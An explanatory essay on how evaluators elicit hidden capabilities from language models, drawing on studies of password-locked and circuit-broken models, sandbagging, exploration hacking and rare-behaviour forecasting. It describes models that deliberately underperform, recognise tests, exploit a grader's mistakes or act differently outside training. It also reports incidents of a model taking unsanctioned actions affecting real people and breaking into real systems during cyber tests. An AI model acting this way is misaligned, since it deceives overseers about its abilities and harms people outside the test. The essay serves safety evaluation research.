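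This test can misclassify a model that fails deliberately. Suppose a model works out every sum and then adds one to the result. Its answers change with the numbers but not with the wording, so the test would classify it as a model that tries to add and always fails. Only a prompt that stopped it adding one would correct this misclassification. Harding and Sharadin accept that tests of behaviour can fall short and that evaluators may have to examine the computation inside the model.

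| Case | By default | If it tried | Within a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that types at random proves a theorem once | No | No | No |
| A model solves problems only when the prompt asks for working | No | Yes | Yes |
| A model could write malware but refuses | No | Yes | Yes, if the tester can get past the refusal |
| A model learns a new skill from a week of training | No | No | Yes, if the budget covers the training |

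Harding and Sharadin also draw on the distinction the linguist Noam Chomsky made in 1965 between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, the use of that knowledge in actual speech. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence hasn't forgotten the grammar. Psychologists study a similar gap in the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which people can't recall a word they know. For Harding and Sharadin, a better prompt improves a model's performance without changing its competence.

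People can use this distinction to excuse any failure by saying that the model had the competence but the conditions were wrong. A claim of hidden competence therefore needs separate evidence, such as success under another prompt or traces of the answer inside the network.

### Ways a capability can stay hidden

| Why the capability does not show | Example | What may bring it out |
|---|---|---|
| The model usually does something else | It can find six solutions to a puzzle but keeps giving the same one | Another prompt, or more samples |
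| Post-training suppressed it | A chatbot refuses a request that its base model would have answered | A prompt that gets past the refusal, or more training |
| Training locked it | A model performs well only when a secret password is in the prompt | The password, or more training |
| The model withholds it strategically | It recognises a test and answers badly to avoid restrictions | A test it doesn't recognise, or more training |
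| The network encodes it but the model almost never writes it | It can recognise an author's name but not recall it | A prompt that offers the name for checking |

The same poor test score can come from any of these. Researchers can lock a capability on purpose, as in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) and *The Elicitation Game*, so they can test elicitation methods on capabilities they know the model has.

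In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that a model encodes internally but almost never outputs. They gave three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they collected one greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1, and added the true answer if it was missing. Another language model graded the answers. They then paired each right answer with each wrong one and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher.

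Some of their scores came from the model's output probabilities. Another came from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside the network. They trained the probe to separate right from wrong answers on other questions, so it could not have learned the test answers from its training. One test question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are Gemma's scores:

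| Answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" when asked to check it | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW (wrong) | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group (wrong) | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines (wrong) | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis (wrong) | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |

Each of the eight pairs has a right and a wrong answer. The model was more likely to write the right answer in three pairs, while the right answer scored higher in five pairs with the checking prompt and in all eight with the probe. However, the probe gave even "Volvo Buses" a score below one half, so it ranked every pair correctly but classed no answer as right.

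Across all questions, the probe's knowledge score was on average 40% higher than the best score from output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama, where the checking prompt worked well. On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the true answer had not appeared in 1,000 samples. The share was 7.2% when counting only questions where no right answer appeared in any wording and the true answer had a probability below 0.01.

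Chance affects these last figures in two ways. An answer with a probability of 0.001 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples, so an answer that was never written can just be rare. A random ranking would also sometimes put the right answer first, one time in five when there are four wrong answers. The samples contained no right answer for 56% of questions. Luck alone could explain the 9% only if those questions had about five wrong candidates each, and hard questions about spouses and authors probably produced many more.

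Using the probe to choose among the samples raised accuracy from 21.2% under greedy decoding to 23.7%. The probe would have reached 32.0% if the true answer had always been among the candidates. A perfect judge choosing among the original samples would have reached 44.3%, though Gekhman and colleagues suspect that some of those right answers were guesses. The probe could recognise answers the model never wrote only because the experimenters had supplied them.

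### From "a prompt produced it" to "the model had it"

Someone who credits a model with a capability after finding a successful prompt relies on an argument like this:

1. With the new prompt, the model reliably performs the task.
2. The prompt did not change the model's weights.
3. The prompt did not supply the answers or the method for finding them.
4. The tester did not pick the prompt because it happened to suit the test items.
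5. Therefore the model already had the capability.

Repeated tests can establish reliability, and no prompt changes the weights. The other two premises are much harder to defend.

A prompt with worked solutions may teach the model a method. The eight solved problems that Wei and colleagues put before each question contained no test answers, but they showed how to set out a solution. The prompt "Let's think step by step" contains no arithmetic, so the large gain it gave an early OpenAI model on GSM8K is better evidence that the model could already do the sums.

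In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested whether the examples in a prompt need correct answers. They had base models label the examples, used those labelled examples in the next round's prompt, and made the labels logically consistent. This closed 83% to 100% of the accuracy gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples, so correct labels from outside added little. But when training used about 30,000 examples instead of 2,000, models trained on correct labels improved more than models trained without them.

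Cues can supply part of an answer by removing wrong options, as the extra facts in Hou and Tang's puzzles did. Crossing out two of four options raises a random guesser's score from 25% to 50%, so we need to compare a model's gain from such a cue with a guesser's. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) tests the model on tasks with several steps, with nothing supplied, with correct results for the earlier steps, and with false ones. Suppose a model has to read numbers off a chart and add them up. If it scores 30% unaided and 90% when the prompt lists the numbers, it can add, but the prompt supplied numbers that it often couldn't read off the chart itself.

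### Counting the bits

Counting bits gives a rough check on whether a prompt could have supplied the answers. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one of $N$ equally likely possibilities takes $\log_2 N$ bits. If a tester writes 1,000 prompts without seeing the answers and keeps the one that scores best, that choice can add at most about 10 bits of information about the test. An answer to a four-option question holds 2 bits, so the answers to 100 such questions hold 200 bits.

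Ten bits could specify five of those answers, which would raise a guesser's expected score from 25% to about 29%. Selecting the best prompt can raise the score further, because it doesn't have to fully determine the answer to any question. If each of the 1,000 prompts makes a model guess in a different random way, the best score on the 100 questions will be about 40%. On new questions, the winning prompt would fall back to 25%. With 1,000 questions instead of 100, the best score would be just under 30%.

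Choosing a prompt by its score on the test items can therefore produce a sizable false gain on a short test, but not a huge one on a long test. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 phrases on MultiArith, a choice that carries 4 bits of information, and the best phrase raised accuracy by 61 percentage points.

The limit is much looser when a program searches for the wording of the prompt. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry about 156 bits, enough in principle for 78 four-option answers. A page of text could list the answers to hundreds of questions.

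The number of bits in a prompt also doesn't measure the work that went into choosing them. Naming the one workable proof strategy out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, but finding it might take a mathematician years. A model given the strategy in its prompt doesn't have to do that work.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a few well-chosen bits of information can improve a small model's answers. The small model, Claude Haiku, attempted problems in mathematics, science and programming, then improved its answers by asking a larger model, Claude Opus, yes-or-no questions. Ten questions per problem recovered 23% to 72% of the performance gap between the two models on standard tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones.

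This help provides far more information than choosing one prompt for a whole test, because at ten bits each, 1,000 problems receive 10,000 bits. Ten bits can specify any whole number below 1,000, so they could contain the entire answer to some mathematics problems. They could not contain a long program, so Haiku must have supplied most of the code. But Haiku may have been unable to make the few decisions that made the code work, and a low bit count can't rule that out when a better solver chose the bits.

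### Small changes to the weights

Similarly, if training greatly improves a model with only a tiny change to its weights, the model probably already had most of what it needed. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), by Donoway and colleagues, tested how small the change could be. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters (individual weights) closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, still a tiny share of the billions in a typical model. The paper presents the relationship between parameters trained and performance recovered only as a "potential route" to distinguishing elicitation from teaching.

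Ten parameters stored at 16 bits each hold up to 160 bits, and 100 hold up to 1,600, so changing even this few parameters could carry much more information than a choice among 1,000 prompts.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained 13 numbers (208 bits) that adjusted the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct through fixed random patterns. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning with the same 13 numbers reached 83%. The researchers suggest that the model already had the knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as longer answers.

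However, another part of the same paper gives the untrained model's GSM8K score as 88.2%, which would leave a gain of only about three points. The gains on harder tests are larger:

| Test | Untrained | 13 parameters | All parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 64.6% | 74.6% | 78.2% |
| AMC 2023 | 30.0% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3% | 16.0% | 20.0% |

Morris and colleagues took the first and last columns from another group's work, so differences in the test set-up may also account for some of these gains.

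Their comparison of model sizes provides more convincing evidence that the training drew on something already in the model. The smallest updates improved only the larger models. Llama models also needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to do equally well, possibly because Qwen had met similar problems in its original training. But a small update can take a long search to find. The GSM8K training used 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each in three rounds, so finding those 208 bits took 90,000 marked answers.

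Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much useful information a model absorbs in training. Just before the model trains on example $i$, they record its loss $\ell_i$, which in bits is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gives to the correct answer. They then subtract the average loss of the finished model on new examples, $L_{\text{test}}$, and add up the differences:

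$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ell_i-L_{\text{test}}\right)$$

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/16, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/2 to the correct answers for four training examples. Its losses are 4, 2, 1 and 1 bits. If the finished model's average loss is 1 bit, subtracting that from each loss gives an excess description length (EDL) of 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 4 bits. Training on random labels gives an EDL of about zero, because nothing in them helps with new examples.

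When a model already has a skill, the information it absorbs per example falls steadily as the training set grows, because the first few examples provide nearly all the information it needs. When it has to learn the skill, the amount per example may rise at first, since the model may not generalise on a task with several parts until the examples have covered them all. Learning the answer format can obscure this difference, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

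The best support comes from models whose training the researchers controlled. Teaching a model a relevant skill beforehand, such as multiplication written with operators, cut the information it needed for the later task by a factor of about 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* applies the measure to several model families and kinds of task. It reports that when a model had the relevant knowledge, a few bits from a single example were often enough to bring out much of its best performance.

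Donoway and colleagues explain the power of single examples by describing a learner that must choose among many rules. If only one of 1,000 equally likely rules predicts "yes" for some example, a "yes" identifies the rule and provides about 10 bits. But they are wrong that a label's mutual information with the rule can exceed the label's entropy. Mutual information is an average, and a "yes" would occur only one time in 1,000 here. A yes-or-no label can't provide more than one bit on average. Their point about elicitation still holds, because a model that has already narrowed the task to a few familiar possibilities needs very little information to choose one.

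Even if a small intervention makes a model succeed at a task, that doesn't prove the model already had the whole capability. Suppose a model can multiply, but its training data didn't include the exchange rate between two currencies. Adding a three-digit rate to the prompt, about 10 bits of information, could raise its accuracy on conversions from almost zero to almost 100%. The model had nearly everything it needed, but it couldn't have converted the money without the rate. If the task were dangerous, the missing number could be what prevented the model from doing it.

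### Controls

Several controls can help to show whether a gain came from the model or from the prompt.

| Control | Result that favours the model | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| New test items, unused in choosing the prompt | The gain persists | The prompt may still teach a method |
| An irrelevant prompt of the same length | No similar gain | Irrelevant text can have effects of its own |
| The same prompt on a weaker or untrained model | That model does not improve | It may be unable to use the help |
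| False hints in place of true ones | The gain mostly remains | The model may notice and ignore the false hints |
| More samples from the original prompt | Some are correct | With few possible answers, some will be lucky |

Testing on new items is the simplest remedy for a prompt that merely suits the test, and it would immediately expose the guesser with the 40% score. It doesn't help if the prompt contains a general method, because the method works on new items too. The row of dots in Wei and colleagues' experiment served as a form of irrelevant prompt and hardly changed accuracy.

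Trying the prompt on a weaker model is informative mainly when that model succeeds. If a model that can't otherwise do algebra solves algebra problems when given the prompt, the prompt probably contains the algebra. If the weaker model fails, the prompt may still contain the solution in a form that only a stronger model can use. Testing on an untrained network is especially important for soft prompts, which are tuned vectors instead of words, because Genewein and colleagues used them to get good coin-flip predictions from a network with random weights.

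Changing the task slightly can also show how far a capability extends. Holtzman and Tan, in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, describe earlier work on shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the letter a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Models handled shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, but did much worse with others. A tester who tried only a shift of 13 would have wrongly concluded that the models could handle shift ciphers in general.

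### Prompting as an instrument

Holtzman and Tan use this example to argue that prompting is a scientific instrument, like a behavioural experiment on an unfamiliar organism. Researchers found chain-of-thought reasoning by prompting, before anyone knew what to look for inside a network. Critics object that searching for the best prompt resembles p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many statistical analyses and reports the one that gives the desired result. Holtzman and Tan reply that a model alone produces only probabilities. Evaluators can test it only in combination with a prompt and a decoding method, and if a better prompt gives better results, the combination has that capability.

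Their reply justifies looking for better prompts, but it doesn't address the problem of choosing prompts by their scores on the test questions. If a prompt scores 40% on the questions used to choose it and 25% on new ones, the combination of model and prompt hasn't gained a capability.

If only combinations of a model and a prompt have capabilities, there may also be no exact answer to how much each contributed. A tester could start with "think step by step", then add a hint, a worked example and a textbook chapter, and finally train the model on the whole subject. Each step supplies a little more, and no single step clearly turns elicitation into teaching. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* describes a similar disagreement about post-training. People who think post-training teaches specific skills can point to OpenMathInstruct 2, a set of mathematics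 problems on which performance kept improving with up to 14.3 million training examples.

There is no sharp line between the two, but many cases are clear. "Let's think step by step" doesn't contain the answer to an arithmetic problem, while "output 57" does. In less clear cases, someone worried about misuse may care more about who could have written a hint than about whether it added something. Almost any attacker could find a hint in a standard textbook, but a hint that took an expert months to find may not be available to them.

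## Experiments on models trained to hide a capability

Nobody knows how well an ordinary model would do under the best possible prompt, so nobody can tell how much an elicitation method has missed. Researchers get around this by training a capable model to perform badly except under a condition they control. They measure its performance with and without the condition, then score each method by how much of the lost performance it recovers without the condition. If the model solves 45% of problems under the condition and 5% otherwise, a method that raises the 5% to 35% has closed three quarters of the gap.

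The founding study is *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, by Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues. They define a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. Asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but including a French–English dictionary in the prompt is not, because the dictionary supplies the ability to translate. A capability is hidden from anyone who doesn't know a prompt that works, so it can be hidden from an evaluator but available to whoever trained the model.

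### How a password lock works

Greenblatt and colleagues trained each locked model to imitate good answers when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model's answers when it did not. The usual password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", which they put before and after the problem. This sentence doesn't explain how to solve the problem, so it can't have supplied the better answers. Four in five prompts paired with weak answers contained a wrong password, which taught the model to respond only to the correct one.

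One locked model, with 7 billion parameters, solved about 3% of the competition problems in MATH without the password and roughly 45% with it. Adding up to ten solved examples to the prompt made no difference, and neither did two simple jailbreaks (prompts meant to get past a model's training) or a paraphrase of the password. Of the prompts tried, only the password and very close variants raised accuracy.

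### Unlocking with demonstrations

Fine-tuning on correct answers worked far better than these prompts. When the task required a long answer, such as a program or a worked solution, training on a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, this took a few hundred demonstrations. This is probably because a multiple-choice answer contains far fewer bits of information than a worked solution can.

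Fine-tuning on algebra solutions also restored performance in geometry, and fine-tuning on either programming or mathematics helped with the other. This held even when each subject had its own password. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have removed a general tendency to answer badly, since algebra solutions are unlikely to have taught the model to program.

Poor demonstrations limited what fine-tuning could recover. When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked model ended up better than Llama-7B but often well below its own performance with the password, and adding more demonstrations did not close the gap. A developer who tests a new model by fine-tuning it on answers from an older one can underestimate the new model for the same reason. Fine-tuning also fell short on a task that involved explaining faults in programs, probably because the model couldn't imitate the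 reference explanations well. When the demonstrations came from the strongest model available, fine-tuning came very close to full performance on every task.

### Unlocking with rewards

Greenblatt and colleagues tried simple forms of reinforcement learning for cases where an evaluator can grade answers but has no good ones to show the model. In one, the locked model wrote 640 answers, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times. The method recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and on explaining faults, provided that the locked model imitated a good enough weak model. It did much worse on MATH, where a weak model with 1 billion parameters hardly ever found a right answer. It failed completely when the researchers had trained the locked model to write random tokens.

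Reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model produces, so it depends on right answers being common enough to appear in the samples. If one answer in 1,000 is right, a round of 640 answers has a 47% chance of containing at least one right answer. If one in a million is right, all 32,000 answers from the 50 rounds have only a 3% chance of containing one.

More recent experiments show more clearly that training with rewards can fail to bring out a hidden capability. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models to hold back on particular tasks. Some of these models resisted reinforcement learning but quickly recovered after fine-tuning on correct examples.

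Combining fine-tuning with reinforcement learning can help when good examples are scarce. Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, used weaker models to write the demonstrations and mark the answers. With reinforcement learning alone, the locked model nearly always learned to exploit the marker's mistakes. Fine-tuning alone fell short when the weaker model was much weaker than the locked one. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning recovered 88% to 99% of full performance, according to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations*. The combination worked only if the model could not tell training from deployment, because otherwise it could perform well in training and go back to hiding its capability afterwards.

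### Circuit-broken models

*The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter and colleagues, introduced circuit-broken models, whose lock is harder to undo than a password lock alone. These are password-locked models given further training, based on a method called circuit breaking, that disrupts their internal activity whenever the password is absent.

On multiple-choice questions, prompting drew out the hidden capability of both password-locked and circuit-broken models. Steering, which changes the numbers inside the network while it runs, failed. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning wherever an evaluator has the access it requires.

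Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, later tested several methods on models from that study. Two of the models were built on the base version of Mistral and two on its instruction-tuned version. The figures are accuracies on multiple-choice questions.

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruction-tuned | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned |
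|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| A fixed opening for the answer | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Training selected attention heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

On the password-locked base model, five examples in the prompt beat both kinds of fine-tuning. On the circuit-broken base model, they left accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing, while fine-tuning more than doubled that. But a fixed opening, which is also prompting in a wider sense, gave the highest score of any method on that model. Every method, including the fixed opening, did poorly on the instruction-tuned version.

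The fine-tuning scores are probably low because there were too few examples. In their main comparison, on models instructed to underperform, Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned on only four demonstrations. If they did the same here, the correct answers supplied at most 8 bits of information, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues had needed a few hundred demonstrations for multiple-choice questions. The results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 12 points around the 39.2%. The table is therefore good evidence that an evaluator with only a few examples should try putting them in the prompt, but weak evidence about fine-tuning with many examples.

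The same prompting method can also have opposite effects on different models. When Niyigaba and colleagues simply instructed models to answer badly, adding five solved examples raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on MMLU from 27% to 73% but lowered a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model's from 24% to 16%.

### Steering reconsidered

The bottom row of the table comes from a method that targets attention heads in the network. Niyigaba and colleagues identified the heads that lost the most coordination with related heads when the model switched from answering honestly to hiding its ability, and trained small adjustments to only those heads. This worked much better on the password-locked models than ordinary fine-tuning with the same demonstrations.

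In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) challenge the conclusion that steering fails. They compare a model's internal state when it answers honestly with its state when it hides a capability, and find a direction that separates the two. Earlier steering pushed the state some distance in a chosen direction, while reference-grafting sets the state's position along the separating direction to its honest value. In the model they examined most closely, accuracy stayed low until the position had moved about 60% of the way to the honest value, then rose sharply, so too small a push would have had almost no effect.

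Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, reference-grafting recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on multiple-choice questions, and fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. On the password-locked models released with *The Elicitation Game*, grafting recovered 99% and 94% for the two Mistral versions but only 44% for a Gemma model. On password-locked models for writing programs, grafting recovered 92% to 105% for three models that specialised in code and 39% for a general model.

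The method needs examples of honest behaviour, which is a major limitation. For the password-locked models, Le and colleagues recorded those examples with the password in the prompt, but an evaluator who had the password would not need steering. In a test that found the steering direction without the password or labelled answers, recovery dropped to about 28%. Honest examples from a different task worked well, but a direction found in a model with one kind of lock did little for a model with another kind.

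The method also failed on circuit-broken models. On one that Le and colleagues trained themselves, grafting recovered −11% of the gap, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. On the circuit-broken model released with *The Elicitation Game*, grafting appeared to recover 89% when they looked only at the probabilities of the answer letters. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the recovery fell to 35% once they counted only coherent answers.

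### A prompt that exists and a prompt that someone finds

A password-locked model has a short prompt that makes good answers typical, so its capability is within reach by the definitions used above. But an evaluator may not find that prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues' password is about ten tokens long, so it is one of roughly $10^{47}$ possible prompts of that length, and someone who tries a thousand sensible prompts will almost certainly miss it. They might find a different prompt that works, though. Greenblatt and colleagues tried only a few dozen, so their failures don't rule this out.

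The difficulty of unlocking a model also depends on how much effort went into the lock. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) trained password locks without including wrong passwords among the prompts that should get bad answers. A wrong password in the same format then unlocked the models as fully as the right one, and part of the password unlocked them partly. This worked even on circuit-broken models. Tan and colleagues inserted the stored internal effects of each password instead of its text, but they prove that the two are equivalent. An evaluator who guessed the format could therefore have unlocked the models without knowing the password.

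*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could identify models that were hiding a capability. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a trigger. Under the rules, the trigger could not itself help with the task. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the two models by reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the networks' internal activity. It misjudged four of the five, missing one that was hiding its ability and wrongly flagging all three that weren't.

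The second team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of both locked models. But training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues therefore consider training better for removing hidden underperformance than for detecting it.

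### Temperature and repeated attempts

Greenblatt and colleagues, Le and colleagues, and Niyigaba and colleagues did not test whether changing the temperature or sampling more attempts could unlock a model. *The Elicitation Game* compares prompting, steering and fine-tuning. We therefore can't tell from these experiments whether a prompt beats the best sampling setting on a locked model, though some of their details are relevant.

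Greenblatt and colleagues scored each model on one greedy answer per problem. They also tried training a model to make all tokens equally likely when the password was absent, but found that this hid the capability poorly. If the right token's logit ends up 0.1 above those of 49,999 others, the model picks it about once in 45,000 draws at a temperature of 1, but every time under greedy decoding. In that case, a low temperature could recover the capability without any change to the prompt, because the training flattened the probabilities without changing which token was most likely. The researchers switched to a fixed random distribution, whose top token is unrelated to the right answer.

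Temperature can do much less against a lock that makes a wrong answer the most likely one, because it can't change the ranking of the answers. On a four-option question, a high temperature brings the probability of each letter close to 25%, so it could raise a locked model's score from 2% to about 25%, which is no better than random guessing.

Repeated attempts are more promising on tasks with long answers. Reinforcement learning succeeded on programming, which suggests that the locked model's samples already included some correct programs. An evaluator would still have to compare the locked model's pass@k with that of the weak model it imitates, because the weak model would also solve more problems with more attempts.

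### Whether trained locks resemble natural hiding

A lock made in a laboratory may be much easier to undo than hiding that arises by itself, whether by accident or because a model deliberately underperforms. Greenblatt and colleagues raise much of this concern themselves. Their models could rely on a simple rule about one sentence, while natural hiding may depend on the context in complicated ways. They had also trained the good answers directly into the locked model, which may have kept those answers unusually easy to recover. They warn that their locks are a poor test of prompting methods, since they made no special effort to make the locks resist prompting.

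The researchers also tested whether a lock added late in training is superficial. They trained small networks to apply a sequence of simple functions to a row of digits. Some networks learned the task first and the lock afterwards, while others trained on the locked data from the start. The second group needed two to four times as many demonstrations to be unlocked to the same extent, but the number was still small. This answers the concern about timing, although the lock was still one the researchers had designed.

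Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward models for wrong answers whenever the prompt mentioned an evaluation, varying the wording so that there was no fixed password. Reference-grafting recovered 95% to 101% of the gap in three model families. But when they rewarded a model for hiding its ability over a longer, freely written answer, in three of four runs grafting could not recover the ability without damaging the text. They leave open whether hiding that arises naturally would respond in the same way.

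Some of the locks may also make the methods look more effective than they are. In Le and colleagues' largest model, accuracy was 98 percentage points lower without the password, so the locked model got at most 2% of questions right. To score that far below chance, a model has to compute the right answer and then avoid it, so the answer is probably present inside the network and may be easy to restore. A model that imitates a weaker one may never compute the answer without the password. Taylor and colleagues found that models trained to copy a real weaker model's outputs were harder to detect than models trained from instructions to underperform. They warn that even the models trained to copy may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of goals of their own.

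Greenblatt and colleagues consider their results less informative about ordinary failures of elicitation than about deliberate hiding. In the ordinary case, nobody has trained the model to have good answers ready, so eliciting the capability may take many more demonstrations.

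## What an evaluation can conclude about a model

If a model writes a working cyberattack that the prompt did not supply, an evaluator can conclude that the model is able to write that attack. But if an ordinary model fails a thousand times, the evaluator knows only that it did not produce a working attack with those prompts, settings and number of samples. A better prompt might have produced one.

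Evaluators still need to check successes. OpenAI says evaluation reports need to explain how evaluators looked for reward hacking, in which a system gets credit by exploiting a shortcut in the task or its scoring. But an evaluator can settle most doubts about a success by examining that one output. Failed attempts may show that the model refused or ran out of time, but they can't show what it would have done with another prompt.

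### What zero successes rule out

If a model produces some output with probability $p$ in each sample, the chance of a clean result, with none in $n$ independent samples, is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a behavior never appears in $n$ independent samples, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its true rate is below about $3/n$. If the rate were higher, fewer than one such test in 20 would find no instances.

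| Samples, all clean | Highest plausible rate | Cases this allows per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 259,000 |
| 100 | 2.95% | 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

Tests of long tasks are often near the top of this table. In the summer of 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If every run had an independent 9 in 43 chance of such actions, a test of only five runs would have found none 31% of the time. Even if all 43 runs had found none, a rate of 6.7% would still have been plausible.

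The bound also assumes that the checker catches every case. If it catches only half, the bound doubles to $6/n$. Leaving relevant records out of the search has a similar effect. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, and found three. The search had missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and these contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's later scan of about 481 million transcripts, which found the same four cases and no others as severe.

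### Why more samples do not cover untried prompts

The $3/n$ bound applies only to the prompt and settings that produced the samples. Suppose two evaluators each take 10,000 samples, using prompts drawn at random from those that users would write. The first takes 500 samples from each of 20 prompts, and the second takes one sample from each of 10,000 prompts. Neither gets a success.

The second evaluator can conclude that the average success rate over users' prompts is below 0.03%. The first can conclude that each of the 20 prompts has a success rate below about 0.6%, but knows much less about users' other prompts. If 14% of users' prompts worked every time, a random set of 20 would still miss all of them about one time in 20. Taking a million samples from each of the same 20 prompts would not reduce that chance.

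When prompts take no effort to write, sampling once from each of many random prompts gives at least as good a chance of a success as sampling many times from each of a few. The chances are equal only if every prompt has the same success rate. In practice, good prompts take work, and an evaluator who revises a promising prompt after seeing its results may do better than one who tries thousands of random prompts.

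Random prompts would also almost never include a locked model's password. The model's average success rate over users' prompts would therefore be close to zero. The evaluator's conclusion would be correct, but it would not help against somebody who knows the password.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

A test that produces no unwanted outputs can still show how close the model came to producing one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query produces the unwanted output. They use the highest values in a small test to predict the highest value in a much larger set of queries.

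Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Using the statistics of extreme values, Jones and colleagues argue that for large $n$ it approximately follows a straight line on a suitable scale:

$$\ln\big(-\ln Q(n)\big)\approx c-d\,\ln n$$

They fit the constants $c$ and $d$ to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test, then extend the line. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 exceeds a probability of $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 exceeds $10^{-4}$. A tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies the exponent by two thirds. If the pattern continues, the best of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about $10^{-2.7}$, or 0.2%, and the best of a million about 6.5%, although no query in the test was likely to work in a thousand tries.

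To test the method, Jones and colleagues needed far more queries than people could write, so they used a "helpful-only" version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not trained to refuse harmful requests, to generate questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

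The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large. Most of these tests used the probability of one exact sentence, which could be extremely small. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the best query would work more than half the time.

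The forecasts assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model and that ordinary users may find new uses for it. OpenAI similarly warns that AI use has changed so much in a few years that older public conversations may not reveal the failures in current traffic.

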